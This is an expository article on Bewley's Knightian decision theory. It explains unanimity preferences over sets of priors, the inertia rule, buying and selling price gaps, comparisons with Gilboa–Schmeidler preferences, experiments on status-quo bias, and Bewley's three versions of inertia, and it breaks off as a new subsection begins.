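# Order-dependent outcomes when an agent accepts only unanimously better trades

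## Preference by unanimity and the rule of staying put

Knightian decision theory describes how an agent chooses when it considers several probability distributions plausible and cannot settle on one. The agent prefers one option to another only when the first has the higher expected value under all of the distributions, and otherwise it keeps what it has. The economist Truman Bewley set out the theory in 1986 and named it after Frank Knight, who in 1921 had distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Such an agent turns down many trades that a conventional decision maker would accept. When it does trade, the order of the offers can determine what it ends up holding.

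### States, expected utility and a single prior

Decision theorists divide an uncertain situation into *states*, the different ways the world could turn out, exactly one of which will be actual. An option is a list of payoffs, one per state. With two states, for example, the option A = (16, 8) pays 16 in state 1 and 8 in state 2. The payoffs are amounts of *utility*, a scale on which each further unit counts the same for the agent, so aversion to ordinary risk plays no part. A *prior* is one probability distribution over the states. With two states, the probability p of state 1 determines the prior, because state 2 has probability 1 − p. The *expected utility* of an option under a prior is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. For A this is 16p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 8p, or 12 if the two states are equally likely.

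An agent with one prior computes one number per option and prefers the option with the larger number, so its ranking is complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it also finds X at least as good as Z. Conversely, Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, showed that an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive, and meet a few further conditions, ranks options as though it had exactly one prior and one utility function. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) points out that most economic analysis assumes completeness and transitivity.

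Completeness is more demanding than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of estimating how likely it is that the world will be over four degrees hotter on average by 2080. One might answer 0.75, but it is hard to see what would favour that figure over 0.7497. An agent with complete preferences still needs an answer that precise, because for every price it must have a view on whether the price or a bet on the event is worth more.

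Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, grants that when people know the odds and the gambles repeat often, average results come close to expected values, and departing from the standard theory would be foolish. He sees no normative case for completeness when the odds are unknown. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the encyclopedia, goes further and says that an agent with a determinate probability for every hypothesis fails to give the evidence its due.

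### What remains when completeness goes

Bewley kept essentially all of Anscombe and Aumann's assumptions except completeness. He works with strict preference, written X ≻ Y for "the agent prefers X to Y". An option that pays at least as much in every state, and more in some, is better. Preference is transitive, and no option is better than itself. If Y is better than X, so is anything close enough to Y; this is the continuity condition, which he regards as merely technical. Most of the work falls to *independence*. For any options X, Y and Z, and any number a strictly between 0 and 1,

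Y ≻ Z if and only if aX + (1 − a)Y ≻ aX + (1 − a)Z.

Each mixture can be read as a lottery that yields X with probability a. X is equally likely in both lotteries, so it should not affect which one is better. Two further assumptions link preferences conditional on an event to overall preferences and require the agent to respect any objective probabilities.

From these assumptions Bewley derives a closed, convex set Π of probability distributions such that

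X ≻ Y if and only if E_π(X) > E_π(Y) for every π in Π,

where E_π(X) is the expected utility of X under the prior π. ("Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary; "convex", that it includes every average of two of its members.) Π is the agent's *set of priors*, and the relation it defines is *unanimous preference*. The agent does not weigh the priors against each other. There is no second layer of probabilities saying which prior is the likelier one, since that would collapse the set back into a single prior.

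The assumptions imply a set of priors without mentioning one. Independence implies that only the difference between two options matters, so the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers the change X − Y to no change. The sum of two changes that the agent counts as improvements is also an improvement, and so is any improvement scaled up or down, so these changes form a convex cone with its tip at zero. By a standard theorem on separating planes, the cone can be recovered from the half-spaces that contain it, and each half-space corresponds to a list of weights, one per state. None of the weights can be negative, because a gain in any state is always an improvement. Rescaled to sum to one, each list of weights is a probability distribution, or prior.

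The agent's preferences are complete exactly when Π contains a single prior. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) note in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* that the size of Π therefore measures both how much ambiguity (the usual modern word for Knight's uncertainty) the agent perceives and how incomplete its preferences are.

In Bewley's theorem, the incompleteness is confined to beliefs. The version that also derives the utility function assumes that preferences are complete within any one state, so the agent has a definite utility function and lacks only definite probabilities. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, drops completeness from the Anscombe–Aumann axioms altogether. The result is a set of expected-utility functions in which the utilities can vary as well as the probabilities, and may even depend on the state.

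Bewley did not claim to have discovered the theorem. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had already developed a version of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theory that does not assume completeness. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) had to strengthen the conditions of one of the theorems. The statistician Cedric Smith had presented the set-of-priors result informally in 1961. Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, described that paper as showing that Savage's assumptions can be relaxed without greatly affecting the results. Bewley came to the subject from labour economics, after failing to explain rigid wages and layoffs by risk aversion and asymmetric information. His paper circulated at Yale as a Cowles Foundation discussion paper from November 1986 but was not published in a journal until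 2002.

### Five options

This example has two states and five options, with payoffs in utility. The agent's set of priors is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for p, the probability of state 1.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility | At p = 0.4 | At p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 16 | 8 | 8 + 8p | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 16 − 8p | 12.8 | 11.2 |
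| A+ | 17 | 9 | 9 + 8p | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| A- | 15 | 7 | 7 + 8p | 10.2 | 11.8 |

Expected utility is linear in p, so if the difference between two options' expected utilities is positive at both 0.4 and 0.6, it is positive everywhere in between, and only the two ends need checking.

S is worth 10 under every prior. The lowest expected value among the others is 10.2, for A- at p = 0.4, so A, B, A+ and A- each beat S under every prior. In both states, A+ yields one unit more than A, and A yields one unit more than A-, so A+ beats A and A beats A- under every prior.

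B's expected utility minus A's is (16 − 8p) − (8 + 8p) = 8 − 16p, which is +1.6 at p = 0.4 and −1.6 at p = 0.6. The difference is 7 − 16p for A+, falling from +0.6 to −2.6, and 9 − 16p for A-, falling from +2.6 to −0.6. All three differences change sign inside the interval, so B is *incomparable* with A, A+ and A-, meaning that in each pair neither option has the higher expected utility under every prior and the two are not equal under every prior.

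The number of unranked pairs depends on the width of the interval. If the interval is narrowed to 0.45–0.55, A+ beats B and B beats A-, each by at least 0.2, so only A and B remain unranked.

With the original interval and all five options available at once, A+ and B are *undominated*, meaning no available option beats them. Lopomo and colleagues distinguish this from being *optimal*, which requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative under every prior. No option in the table is optimal. For an agent with one prior, the two terms are equivalent, because an option that no alternative beats is at least as good as all of them.

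### Incomparability is not indifference

An agent that prefers neither A nor B may find them equally good, or it may be undecided. In Kaplan's account, an agent is indifferent if it has judged the options equally preferable, and undecided if it has made no such judgement. The distinction is exact in Bewley's theory, because the agent is indifferent between X and Y only if they have equal expected utility under every prior in the set.

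The *sweetening test* distinguishes indifference from incomparability. An agent with the single prior p = 0.5 values both A and B at 12, so it is indifferent between them. Adding one unit to A in each state gives A+, which is worth 13, and the agent prefers it to B. Any bonus, however small, would have broken the tie. For the agent with the whole interval of priors, A+ is still incomparable with B, because at p = 0.4 it is worth 0.6 less. The bonus has to exceed 1.6 before the improved A beats B under every prior. At exactly 1.6, the two tie at p = 0.4 and the improved A is worth more under every other prior, which is still not a preference on Bewley's strict definition.

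Indifference is also transitive: an agent indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, is indifferent between X and Z. Incomparability need not be. With the same figures, A+ is incomparable with B, and B with A-, yet A+ is better than A- by two units whatever the odds.

Filling the gaps by calling X at least as good as Y whenever at least one prior supports that verdict makes preferences complete but not transitive. In the example, A- would be at least as good as B (take p = 0.6) and B at least as good as A+ (take p = 0.4), although A- is worse than A+ under every prior. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied such preferences in 2011 under the name "justifiable". Nakamura and Yanagita present them as the opposite of Bewley's unanimity preferences, which are transitive but incomplete. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) covers a wider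 family of preferences, in which a prior can count by degrees instead of being simply in or out. Bewley's are the only transitive members of that family.

An old behaviourist objection to the distinction is that an agent facing an actual choice always takes one thing or the other, and an observer can always read that choice as a preference. Bewley concedes this if preference is defined by choice, because a person who picks X over Y either will or will not accept a small bribe to switch, which leaves no third category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the sweetening test is itself a behavioural difference. That seems right, but only if the observer sees more than one choice and knows how the agent behaves when its preferences don't rank the options, which the theorem does not specify.

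### The inertia rule

Preferences with gaps do not determine choices. Offered A+ and B together, the agent has no reason within the theory to take one over the other, and Bewley notes that without a further assumption its choices among incomparable options would be arbitrary. He adds a *status quo*, the option with which the agent compares a new offer. In the simplest case, this is whatever the agent currently holds. Under the *inertia rule*, the agent accepts an offer only if it is unanimously preferred to the status quo. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, presents the rule as a form of caution, on the ground that an agent has no reason to move if it is unsure whether it would be better off.

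An agent that holds S will swap it for any of the other four. One that holds A will swap it for A+ but refuse A- and B. One that holds B will refuse both A and A+, whereas an agent with a single prior of 0.5 would swap B for A+.

Suppose an observer takes every refusal to show that the agent finds its holding at least as good as the offer. If the agent refuses B when it holds A, and refuses A+ when it holds B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as A+. But the agent trades A for A+ whenever it can. No transitive ranking fits all three responses, so at least one refusal must reflect something other than a ranking. Inertia thus makes incomparability observable in behaviour, and Bewley says that the testable predictions of his theory come largely from the inertia assumption.

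He regarded the emphasis on inertia as the new part of his paper. The statisticians who had worked with sets of priors took it for granted that nobody accepts a gamble unless it is better than nothing, but he had not found this assumption stated or defended anywhere. He defends inertia only as "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", not as a consequence of rationality.

Bewley calls an agent rational if it does the best it can, with reason and the information available, to further its own interests and values. Where such an agent has a preference, its behaviour serves that preference. Bewley rejects the converse, that all behaviour must express some preference, so this standard does not tell the agent what to do where it has none. If it has no preference between A and B, keeping A and swapping it for B are both rational. Bewley accepts this, saying that it would be equally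 rational to choose a plan incomparable with the initial position. The case for inertia, the rule of staying put, therefore has to rest on its effects over a series of choices, above all its protection against a money pump, a run of acceptable trades that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. That protection depends on what counts as the status quo after each trade, and Bewley gives three versions of the inertia assumption that differ on this point.

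## Why several priors make an agent reluctant to trade

Under the inertia rule, an agent that holds H accepts an offer X only if the change from H to X has a positive expected utility, E_π(X − H), under every prior π in its set Π. Because Π is closed, at least one of its members gives that expectation its smallest value, and a change that passes there passes everywhere. The rule therefore reduces to an *acceptance test*:

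accept X when holding H if and only if min E_π(X − H) > 0,

where the minimum is over all the priors in Π.

The minimum expected value of the change across the priors is also the most the agent would pay for the move. Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, measure willingness to pay for a move by the largest amount the agent could give up in every state and still prefer to move. Paying t in every state lowers the expected value of the change by t under every prior, so this limit equals the minimum. If the minimum is negative, the agent moves only if paid more than the shortfall in every state.

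An agent can hold either S = (10, 10) or A = (16, 8) from the earlier example, and its priors put p, the probability of state 1, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Moving from S to A changes the payoffs by (6, −2), which has an expected value of 8p − 2. This is 1.2 at p = 0.4 and 2.8 at p = 0.6, so an agent holding S would give up any amount less than 1.2 to get A. Moving back to S reverses the change, and its expected value is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is −2.8, so an agent holding A would return to S only if it also received more than 2.8.

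The agent's beliefs and tastes are the same in both cases. The test applies the prior least favourable to the move, and that prior depends on the move's direction. An agent with the single prior p = 0.5 would value the move at 2 in either direction.

### Buying and selling prices for a ticket

The simplest case is a ticket that pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Buying it at price a changes the agent's payoffs by (1 − a, −a), with an expected value of p − a. This is lowest at p = 0.4, so the agent buys only if the price is below 0.4. Selling a ticket changes the payoffs by (a − 1, a), with an expected value of a − p. This is lowest at p = 0.6, so the agent sells only if the price is above 0.6. At any price from 0.4 to 0.6, it does neither. Bewley calls 0.4 and 0.6 the lower and upper probabilities of the state and reads them as limits on the agent's bidding and asking prices.

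| Priors for p | Buys below | Sells above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

For this ticket, the gap equals the width of the interval. For any other change, it is the difference between the highest and lowest expected values of the change over the set of priors. Enlarging the set can widen the gap but never narrow it. If the expected value is the same under every prior, there is no gap, which is why Bewley's agent trades in the ordinary way on events with known odds.

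The calculation does not depend on whether the agent already owns a ticket. An agent that has never owned one would also want more than 0.6 to issue a ticket that pays out if state 1 occurs.

The agent refuses to trade at prices between 0.4 and 0.6 because of the inertia rule as well as its priors. Under the *permissive rule*, an agent accepts any offer that is not unanimously worse than its current holding, so the same agent would both buy and sell at 0.5.

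Bewley wanted a theory in which people could disagree without betting, since disagreement is common but betting is rare outside casinos and racetracks. If two agents have single priors that give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.55, both expect to gain from a bet on it at any price in between. If they have sets of priors, they bet on the event only if the lowest probability one of them gives it exceeds the highest probability the other gives it. An agent whose probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.6 and one whose probabilities range from 0.55 to 0.8 have no price at which both would bet. If the second range started at 0.65, any price between 0.6 and 0.65 would suit them both.

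### Why a worst-case agent buys insurance

An agent can respond to a set of priors without any gaps in its preferences. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for an agent that values each option at its lowest expected utility over the set and chooses the option with the highest such value. These preferences are complete, and they also express a dislike of uncertainty. The two rules differ in where they take the minimum:

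- a Bewley agent swaps H for X if min E_π(X − H) > 0;
- a Gilboa–Schmeidler agent swaps H for X if min E_π(X) > min E_π(H).

Suppose state 1 is a house fire, with p again between 0.4 and 0.6, and the owner's holding is H = (0, 10). Ten of the tickets described above would insure the house fully. At 0.55 each, they cost 5.5 and leave the owner with (4.5, 4.5). A Gilboa–Schmeidler owner values each position at its lowest expected value, which is 10(1 − 0.6) = 4 uninsured and 4.5 insured, so it buys. A Bewley owner evaluates the change, (4.5, −5.5), which has an expected value of 10p − 5.5. This is −1.5 at p = 0.4, so the owner refuses.

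The Gilboa–Schmeidler owner values its uninsured house under a pessimistic prior that makes a fire likely. The insured position is worth the same under every prior, so pessimism only makes staying uninsured look worse. A Bewley owner compares the two positions under each prior in turn and buys insurance only if it is better under all of them. It declines because the premium looks too high under the prior that makes a fire least likely.

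The limiting prices for a single ticket show the difference more fully.

| Holding | Bewley agent buys below | Bewley agent sells above | Gilboa–Schmeidler agent buys below | Gilboa–Schmeidler agent sells above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (0, 10) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two agents behave alike from a sure position, but from the exposed position the Gilboa–Schmeidler agent has no gap and acts like an agent with the single prior 0.6. Bewley makes the general point that a Gilboa–Schmeidler agent may behave much like a standard expected-utility maximiser unless it has the same utility in every state.

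A Gilboa–Schmeidler agent accepts every trade that a Bewley agent with the same priors and holding accepts. The worst value of X is at least the worst value of H plus the worst value of the change, X − H, so if the worst value of the change is positive, X has a higher worst value than H. The insurance example shows that the converse fails.

Bewley shows that two people with identical preferences and very unequal exposure to an uncertain event might still find no insurance contract that both prefer to their starting points. He suggests this could explain why many insurance markets do not exist. Chambers and Melkonyan find that the result depends on treating each person's payoffs in each state as fixed. They consider isolated farmers with identical land and preferences, each of whom can prepare more for drought or more for rain. Many plans are undominated, so the farmers may choose different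 ones and could then gain by trading with each other, even though their sets of priors are the same.

### Three accounts of status-quo bias

People often keep what they have even when, starting from nothing, they would have been as likely to choose something else. Economists call this *status-quo bias*. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) cites an experiment by Jack Knetsch in which almost half the participants chose the first of two goods when they owned neither. Among participants given that good at the start and allowed to exchange it for the other, about 90 per cent kept it. In the related *endowment effect*, the least people will accept for a good they own exceeds the most they would pay to acquire it.

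In one account, a person's preferences are incomplete but do not depend on what they own. The person keeps their current holding unless they prefer the alternative. Bewley's agent is an example, and Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, applies the idea to consumer choice generally. For Mandler, this behaviour is consistent with self-interest, so there is no reason to expect it to disappear as people notice what they are doing. His version also covers incomplete tastes, such as those of a consumer who cannot say how many chocolate bars a mug is worth. Bewley's theorem confines incompleteness to beliefs, so it explains little about trades in coffee mugs, where uncertainty hardly seems to be the issue.

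Most behavioural economists use an account in which preferences are complete but change with the endowment. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *loss aversion* model evaluates each option by its gains and losses relative to the current holding, and weights a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A mug is therefore worth more to someone who would lose it than to someone who would gain it. Mandler objects that this treats one person with different endowments as a set of different people. That leaves no common standard for judging whether a trade made the person better off, and it makes many properties of preferences impossible to test. These are drawbacks of using the model, but they do not show that it is false.

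In Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok's model, the endowment instead limits which options the agent considers. With no status quo, the agent maximises an ordinary utility function U over the available options. With a status quo x, it first discards every option outside a set Q(x), which contains x and the options that are "appealing from the perspective of x", and then maximises U over the rest. The agent may therefore keep x even though y has higher utility, because y is outside Q(x). In the version they published in 2005, y is in Q(x) only if it is at least as good as x on each of several criteria.

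Bewley's inertia rule fits this scheme if each prior serves as a criterion. Let Q(x) contain x and everything preferred to x under every prior, and let U be expected utility under one prior from the set. The agent then gives up a holding only for something better under every prior, but chooses like a single-prior agent when it has no holding. Pietro Ortoleva gave axioms for a rule of this kind in 2010. The scheme predicts little until someone specifies Q, because it also covers agents that never move, with Q(x) containing only x, and agents with no bias, with Q(x) containing everything.

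Beliefs cannot cause inertia when the odds are known, so a strong bias toward the status quo in a choice between two gambles with known odds would count against Bewley's explanation and in favour of loss aversion.

A person could also show status-quo bias without an endowment effect. Masatlioglu and Ok prove that loss aversion always implies a gap between buying and selling prices, but some versions of their model have no such gap. They cite field experiments by John List in which the endowment effect faded among experienced traders. On their reading, loss aversion must have faded too, but status-quo bias may have persisted.

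They also show that loss aversion can produce the opposite of status-quo bias. In their example, gaining a mug counts as +1 and losing it as −2, while gaining m dollars counts as m^0.8 and losing m dollars as −2m^0.8. An agent that starts with nothing prefers a mug and 100 dollars (about 40.81) to 103 dollars and no mug (about 40.76). Once it owns the mug and the 100 dollars, it will trade the mug for 3 more dollars, because 3 dollars as a separate gain counts as about 2.41 and losing the mug as only −2. Owning the bundle makes it less attractive because of diminishing sensitivity, the assumption that each further dollar of gain adds less, which can outweigh the extra weight on losses.

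Another test comes from people who may decline to choose. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias* (Gerasimou, 2015) models an agent with a single incomplete preference relation that is the same with or without an endowment. If the agent owns one of two incomparable options, it keeps it. If it owns neither and need not choose, it takes neither, as when an uninsured consumer cannot rank two policies and buys none. Incompleteness can therefore explain both behaviours, which loss aversion does not obviously connect. Gerasimou reports that between 20 and 45 per cent of participants deferred in studies of such choices, but most of the evidence came from hypothetical questionnaires. In his model, status quo bias also cannot overturn a strict preference. If the agent takes only x when it owns neither x nor s, it gives up s for x when it owns s. Masatlioglu and Ok's model allows it to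 keep s, so an experimenter who first established strict preferences could tell the two models apart.

### Experiments with ambiguous gambles

Gilboa–Schmeidler preferences explain the best-known experiments on ambiguity, in which Daniel Ellsberg's subjects preferred to bet on urns with known contents. Bewley's theory leaves these choices undetermined, because the subjects held neither bet at the start, and he concedes that this is an advantage for the rival theory. He sees better evidence for his own in insurance prices. He cites work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth from 1985 that tends to confirm a gap between bidding and asking prices for insurance against an event of vague probability, even when the bidder is the one who would suffer the loss. That is the case in which a Gilboa–Schmeidler agent should bid high. (Bewley also proposed an experiment of his own, with a succession of lotteries.)

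Roca, Hogarth and Maule (2006), in *Ambiguity seeking as a result of the status quo bias*, gave people the ambiguous bet first. In their first experiment, 180 undergraduates at Leeds guessed the colour of a ball for a hypothetical prize of £10. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 in an unknown mixture. A control group of 72 chose an urn, and most preferred the known one. Another 41 students received a ticket for the unknown urn and could exchange it, and the remaining 67 had the same option after choosing their colour. The group sizes and test statistics imply that about 39 per cent of the control group chose the unknown urn, while about 59 per cent of those given a ticket kept it, rising to about 75 per cent among those who had chosen their colour beforehand.

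If the colour is fixed and p is between 0.4 and 0.6, a ticket for the unknown urn is worth 0.4 at worst, so a Gilboa–Schmeidler agent would exchange it for one worth 0.5. A Bewley agent would keep it, because the winning probability might be 0.6. But a Bewley agent would also keep the ticket before choosing a colour, so Bewley's test does not explain the further rise from 59 to 75 per cent. Roca and colleagues suggest that people who have picked a colour expect more regret if they give up a ticket that then wins.

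Their other two experiments, which paid some participants according to the outcomes, gave weaker results. In the second, 78 students chose between urns with three colours of ball, and in the third, 86 students saw the same gambles described as investments. People who had first picked their favourite of three ambiguous gambles kept it significantly more often than a neutral group chose the ambiguous option. When the experimenter assigned the gambles, the difference was in the same direction but not significant in either experiment (p > 0.10 and p = 0.14). Each participant chose both with and without an endowment, and most were consistent. Among those assigned their gambles, whether before or after the neutral choices, reversals were few but mostly favoured the gamble the participant held (seven out of eight in the second experiment and seven out of nine in the third).

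Loss aversion also predicts that people will keep the ambiguous ticket, so these results cannot separate it from incomplete beliefs. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) reports an experiment that could. In it, 143 undergraduates at New York University each made 15 choices between various alternatives and a gamble that paid $10 or $4, depending on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. They were then given the gamble and faced the same 15 alternatives again. There were four groups, one for each combination of known or unknown bag contents for the gamble they owned and for the alternatives. The last two digits of a stock index determined the contents of an unknown bag, so participants could see that the experimenters had no control over them.

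| Bag for the gamble owned | Bag for the alternative | Loss aversion | Incomplete beliefs | Effect of ownership on keeping the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Bias | No bias | +4 points, not significant |
| Known | Unknown | Bias | Bias | +12 points |
| Unknown | Known | Bias | Bias | +10 points |
| Unknown | Unknown | Bias | Bias | +1 point, not significant |

The two significant effects correspond to a premium of 5 to 6 per cent of the expected payoff for giving up the gamble. Incomplete beliefs predict three of the four results, and loss aversion predicts two. Masatlioglu and Ok's model is compatible with all four, but it would have been equally compatible with the opposite pattern.

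The null result with two unknown bags is hard to explain on Bewley's account. Suppose the share of winning chips in an unknown bag could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Exchanging a $10-or-$4 gamble on a known, evenly mixed bag for the same gamble on an unknown one changes the expected payoff by between −$0.60 and +$0.60. If both bags are unknown and their contents can vary independently, the range is −$1.20 to +$1.20, so the agent should be more reluctant to swap. Maltz and Romagnoli prove a similar result for Ortoleva's model under a symmetry assumption about the priors. The null result would make sense if participants treated the two unknown bags as having the same contents, but the experimenters used two different stock indices to fill them.

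The evidence from the two known bags is less decisive than it looks in the table, because only 33 people were in that group and the estimate of 4 points is imprecise enough that the true effect could be around 10. The evidence does count against the strong form of loss aversion that Maltz and Romagnoli calibrated from earlier work, which predicts about 1.5 reversals per person in favour of the gamble owned. The observed average was 0.39, net of reversals the other way.

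Maltz and Romagnoli conjecture that dissimilarity, rather than ambiguity itself, makes options hard to compare. They cite earlier studies that found a gap between buying and selling prices for lotteries with known odds, where people compare a lottery with money. A set of priors cannot produce that gap, because every prior assigns the same known odds, but either loss aversion or incomplete tastes could.

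### Staying put as a policy

The current defence of status-quo maintenance separates what an agent prefers from how it chooses when its preferences do not settle the matter. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) gives the fullest psychological version, dividing rational choice theory into a theory of preference and a theory of "implementation". A person first evaluates the options but may leave some of them unranked. The person then needs a policy for acting on these incomplete preferences, and a conservative policy of keeping what one has can be effective. On this account the endowment effect comes from conservatism in implementation, whereas explanations based on loss aversion place it in the evaluation. The article extends the analysis to the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it.

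Michael Mandler argues similarly in the introduction to his book *Economics without Preferences*. If people with no preference between two options choose arbitrarily every time, they endanger goals they do have, such as greater wealth. The most obvious way to protect those goals is to keep the status quo, a point he had supported in 2005 with a formal result about sequences of choices. On this view, status-quo bias is to be expected in people who look after their interests but cannot rank every option.

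Mandler replaces the single marginal value of a good with a band of values, so that a small gain in the good adds strictly less value than a small loss takes away. The gap between buying and selling prices thus appears again, now for ordinary goods. This is awkward for public policy because people report that a small deterioration in the environment would harm them far more than a small improvement would benefit them, so a wide range of environmental standards passes a cost–benefit test. Economists have often avoided the problem by using the smallest valuations people report, which in Mandler's view biases their advice against public goods.

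*Choices without preferences* allows "coherently arbitrary" policies as well as inertia. For example, an agent that picked p = 0.5 for no particular reason and applied it to every offer would be just as consistent as one that stays put, and it would buy and sell the ticket at the same price. Mandler's claim that status-quo bias consists of "exactly the decisions" that people without preferences should take is therefore too strong, and the need for protection cannot by itself explain why people would settle on inertia. Bewley offers the more modest reason that inertia makes life simpler, since a person who follows it changes plans less often and can ignore many new alternatives.

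## When an accepted trade becomes the new point of comparison

In the five-option example, an agent that holds S = (10, 10) will swap it for A = (16, 8). If someone then offers it B = (8, 16), the agent will accept if it still compares offers with S, because B beats S, but refuse if it now compares them with A, because A and B are incomparable. An agent that kept comparing every offer with S would even trade A+ for A-, losing two units in each state, because A- also beats S.

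Bewley's three versions of the inertia assumption apply to plans rather than to single trades. A plan, which he calls a program, specifies an action for every situation the agent thinks might arise. One plan *dominates* another if the agent unanimously prefers it to the other.

| Version | What counts as new | What the agent compares it with | Effect of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | An opportunity to which the agent had given probability zero | The plan it was following | The new plan becomes the point of comparison |
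| Independent opportunities | A foreseen opportunity, unrelated to the rest of the agent's affairs | The same plan without that opportunity | The point of comparison need not change |
| Loose | An opportunity for which the agent had made no plan | What its existing plan or rules of thumb prescribe | The new plan becomes the point of comparison |

### Surprise

In the surprise version, the agent starts with an undominated plan for everything it thinks might happen. Then something it had thought impossible happens and gives it new choices. If the agent can still carry out its old plan and no plan now available dominates it, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it switches to an undominated plan that dominates the old one, and after the next surprise it compares the available plans with this new plan.

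The agent compares each offer with what it already planned to do, which may differ from keeping what it holds. Suppose it holds S and has arranged to swap it for A tomorrow. If someone unexpectedly offers B today instead, the agent compares B with A and refuses, even though B is better than S. If the agent had planned to keep S and had unexpectedly been offered both A and B, it could have taken either, but it would then have refused to exchange that one for the other.

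An agent can be surprised in this sense only if it gave probability zero to something that then happened. Bewley argues that this is not necessarily irrational, because people have to make assumptions about the world, and a false assumption is irrational only if there was good reason to doubt it. *Reverse Bayesianism* calls an event *unforeseen* if the decision maker gave it no probability or did not know that it could exist, and *unforeseeable* if the available information was objectively insufficient for anyone in that position to think of it. Bewley's surprises need only be unforeseen. In 2005 the bank Lehman Brothers assumed that the worst case for the housing market was a temporary 5 per cent fall in prices over three years. A deeper fall could surprise a planner who relied on that assumption, whether or not the planner should have foreseen it.

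### Independent opportunities

In the version with independent opportunities, the agent chooses one plan at the start that covers every action that may later become available. Each period brings a new opportunity, which is a set of actions that includes leaving the opportunity alone for a payoff of zero. Payoffs from these opportunities add up across periods. A plan has the *inertia property* if, wherever it uses a new opportunity, it dominates the otherwise identical plan that leaves that opportunity alone. The agent compares the two plans as of the moment the opportunity arrives.

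Accepting one trade does not have to change the point of comparison for the next, because each opportunity is always compared with leaving it alone. Someone who owns a share in a ship and later can bet on an unrelated lawsuit only needs to ask whether betting is better than not betting.

Such a plan can be bad if the opportunities are related. Suppose the agent foresees a chance to buy a ticket that pays 1 in state 1, and later a ticket that pays 1 in state 2, each for 0.45. The agent would buy either ticket only at a price below 0.4, so it buys neither if its plan has the inertia property. But the two tickets together cost 0.9 and pay 1 whatever happens, so buying both dominates buying neither.

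Bewley excludes such cases with an independence assumption. If we choose, separately for each opportunity, any probabilities that the agent's priors allow, the set of priors must contain one that combines these choices as if the opportunities were independent, although not every prior in the set has to treat them that way. What the agent knows when an opportunity arrives must also be uninformative about that opportunity's payoffs. Given these conditions and a technical one, Bewley proves that at least one plan is undominated and has the inertia property.

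The proof builds the plan one opportunity at a time:

1. For each opportunity taken alone, choose to leave it if nothing dominates leaving it. Otherwise, choose an undominated way of using it that dominates leaving it. The combined plan then has the inertia property.
2. By a separating-plane argument, each of these choices is the best available under at least one prior about its own opportunity.
3. By independence, the agent's set contains a prior that combines all of these. Because payoffs add up, no other plan has a higher expected utility under this combined prior, so no plan can beat the combined one under every prior.

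Bewley takes this to show that inertia is rational, meaning an agent can follow it without settling for a dominated plan. The theorem does not cover swaps among S, A and B, whose payoffs all depend on the same two states.

### Intransitive choices without a money pump

An agent that foresees a sequence of swaps can make choices that the inertia rule would forbid. Suppose it holds A+ = (17, 9) and knows it will be offered three swaps in order: A+ for B, B for A-, and A- for A+. Only its final holding matters. The inertia rule would have it refuse B, but a plan to accept all three offers ends with A+, which no available option dominates. The agent can therefore choose B over A+, A- over B, and A+ over A-. No transitive ranking fits these choices, but they leave the agent no worse off.

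If the last trade carried a fee of 0.1 in each state, keeping A+ throughout would dominate the plan to accept all three offers. It would also dominate that plan if the third offer had only a 90 per cent chance of arriving, because the agent would then run a 10 per cent risk of being left with A-. In either case, an agent that chooses an undominated plan won't accept all three offers, though it may still swap A+ for B and stop.

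Bewley makes the general point briefly, without an example. If offers come as surprises, each accepted trade raises the agent's expected utility under every prior, so a series of accepted trades cannot leave the agent worse off than when it started. If the agent foresees the offers or thinks them possible, some of its successive choices may be intransitive, but it avoids a money pump because its overall plan is undominated.

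According to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), Bewley introduced inertia to prevent inconsistent series of decisions. Inertia serves this purpose when offers come as a surprise. When the agent foresees the offers, an undominated plan already protects it, so inertia is an unnecessary restriction. Bewley also limits his claim to lotteries that the agent will actually carry out, and allows that the agent's answers to hypothetical questions could be highly intransitive.

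### Insurance that may appear later

The loose version covers any alternative the agent has not planned for, including one it would have thought possible if it had considered the matter. Bewley suggests this is probably the version to use in applications. He also gives an example in which failing to plan is a mistake.

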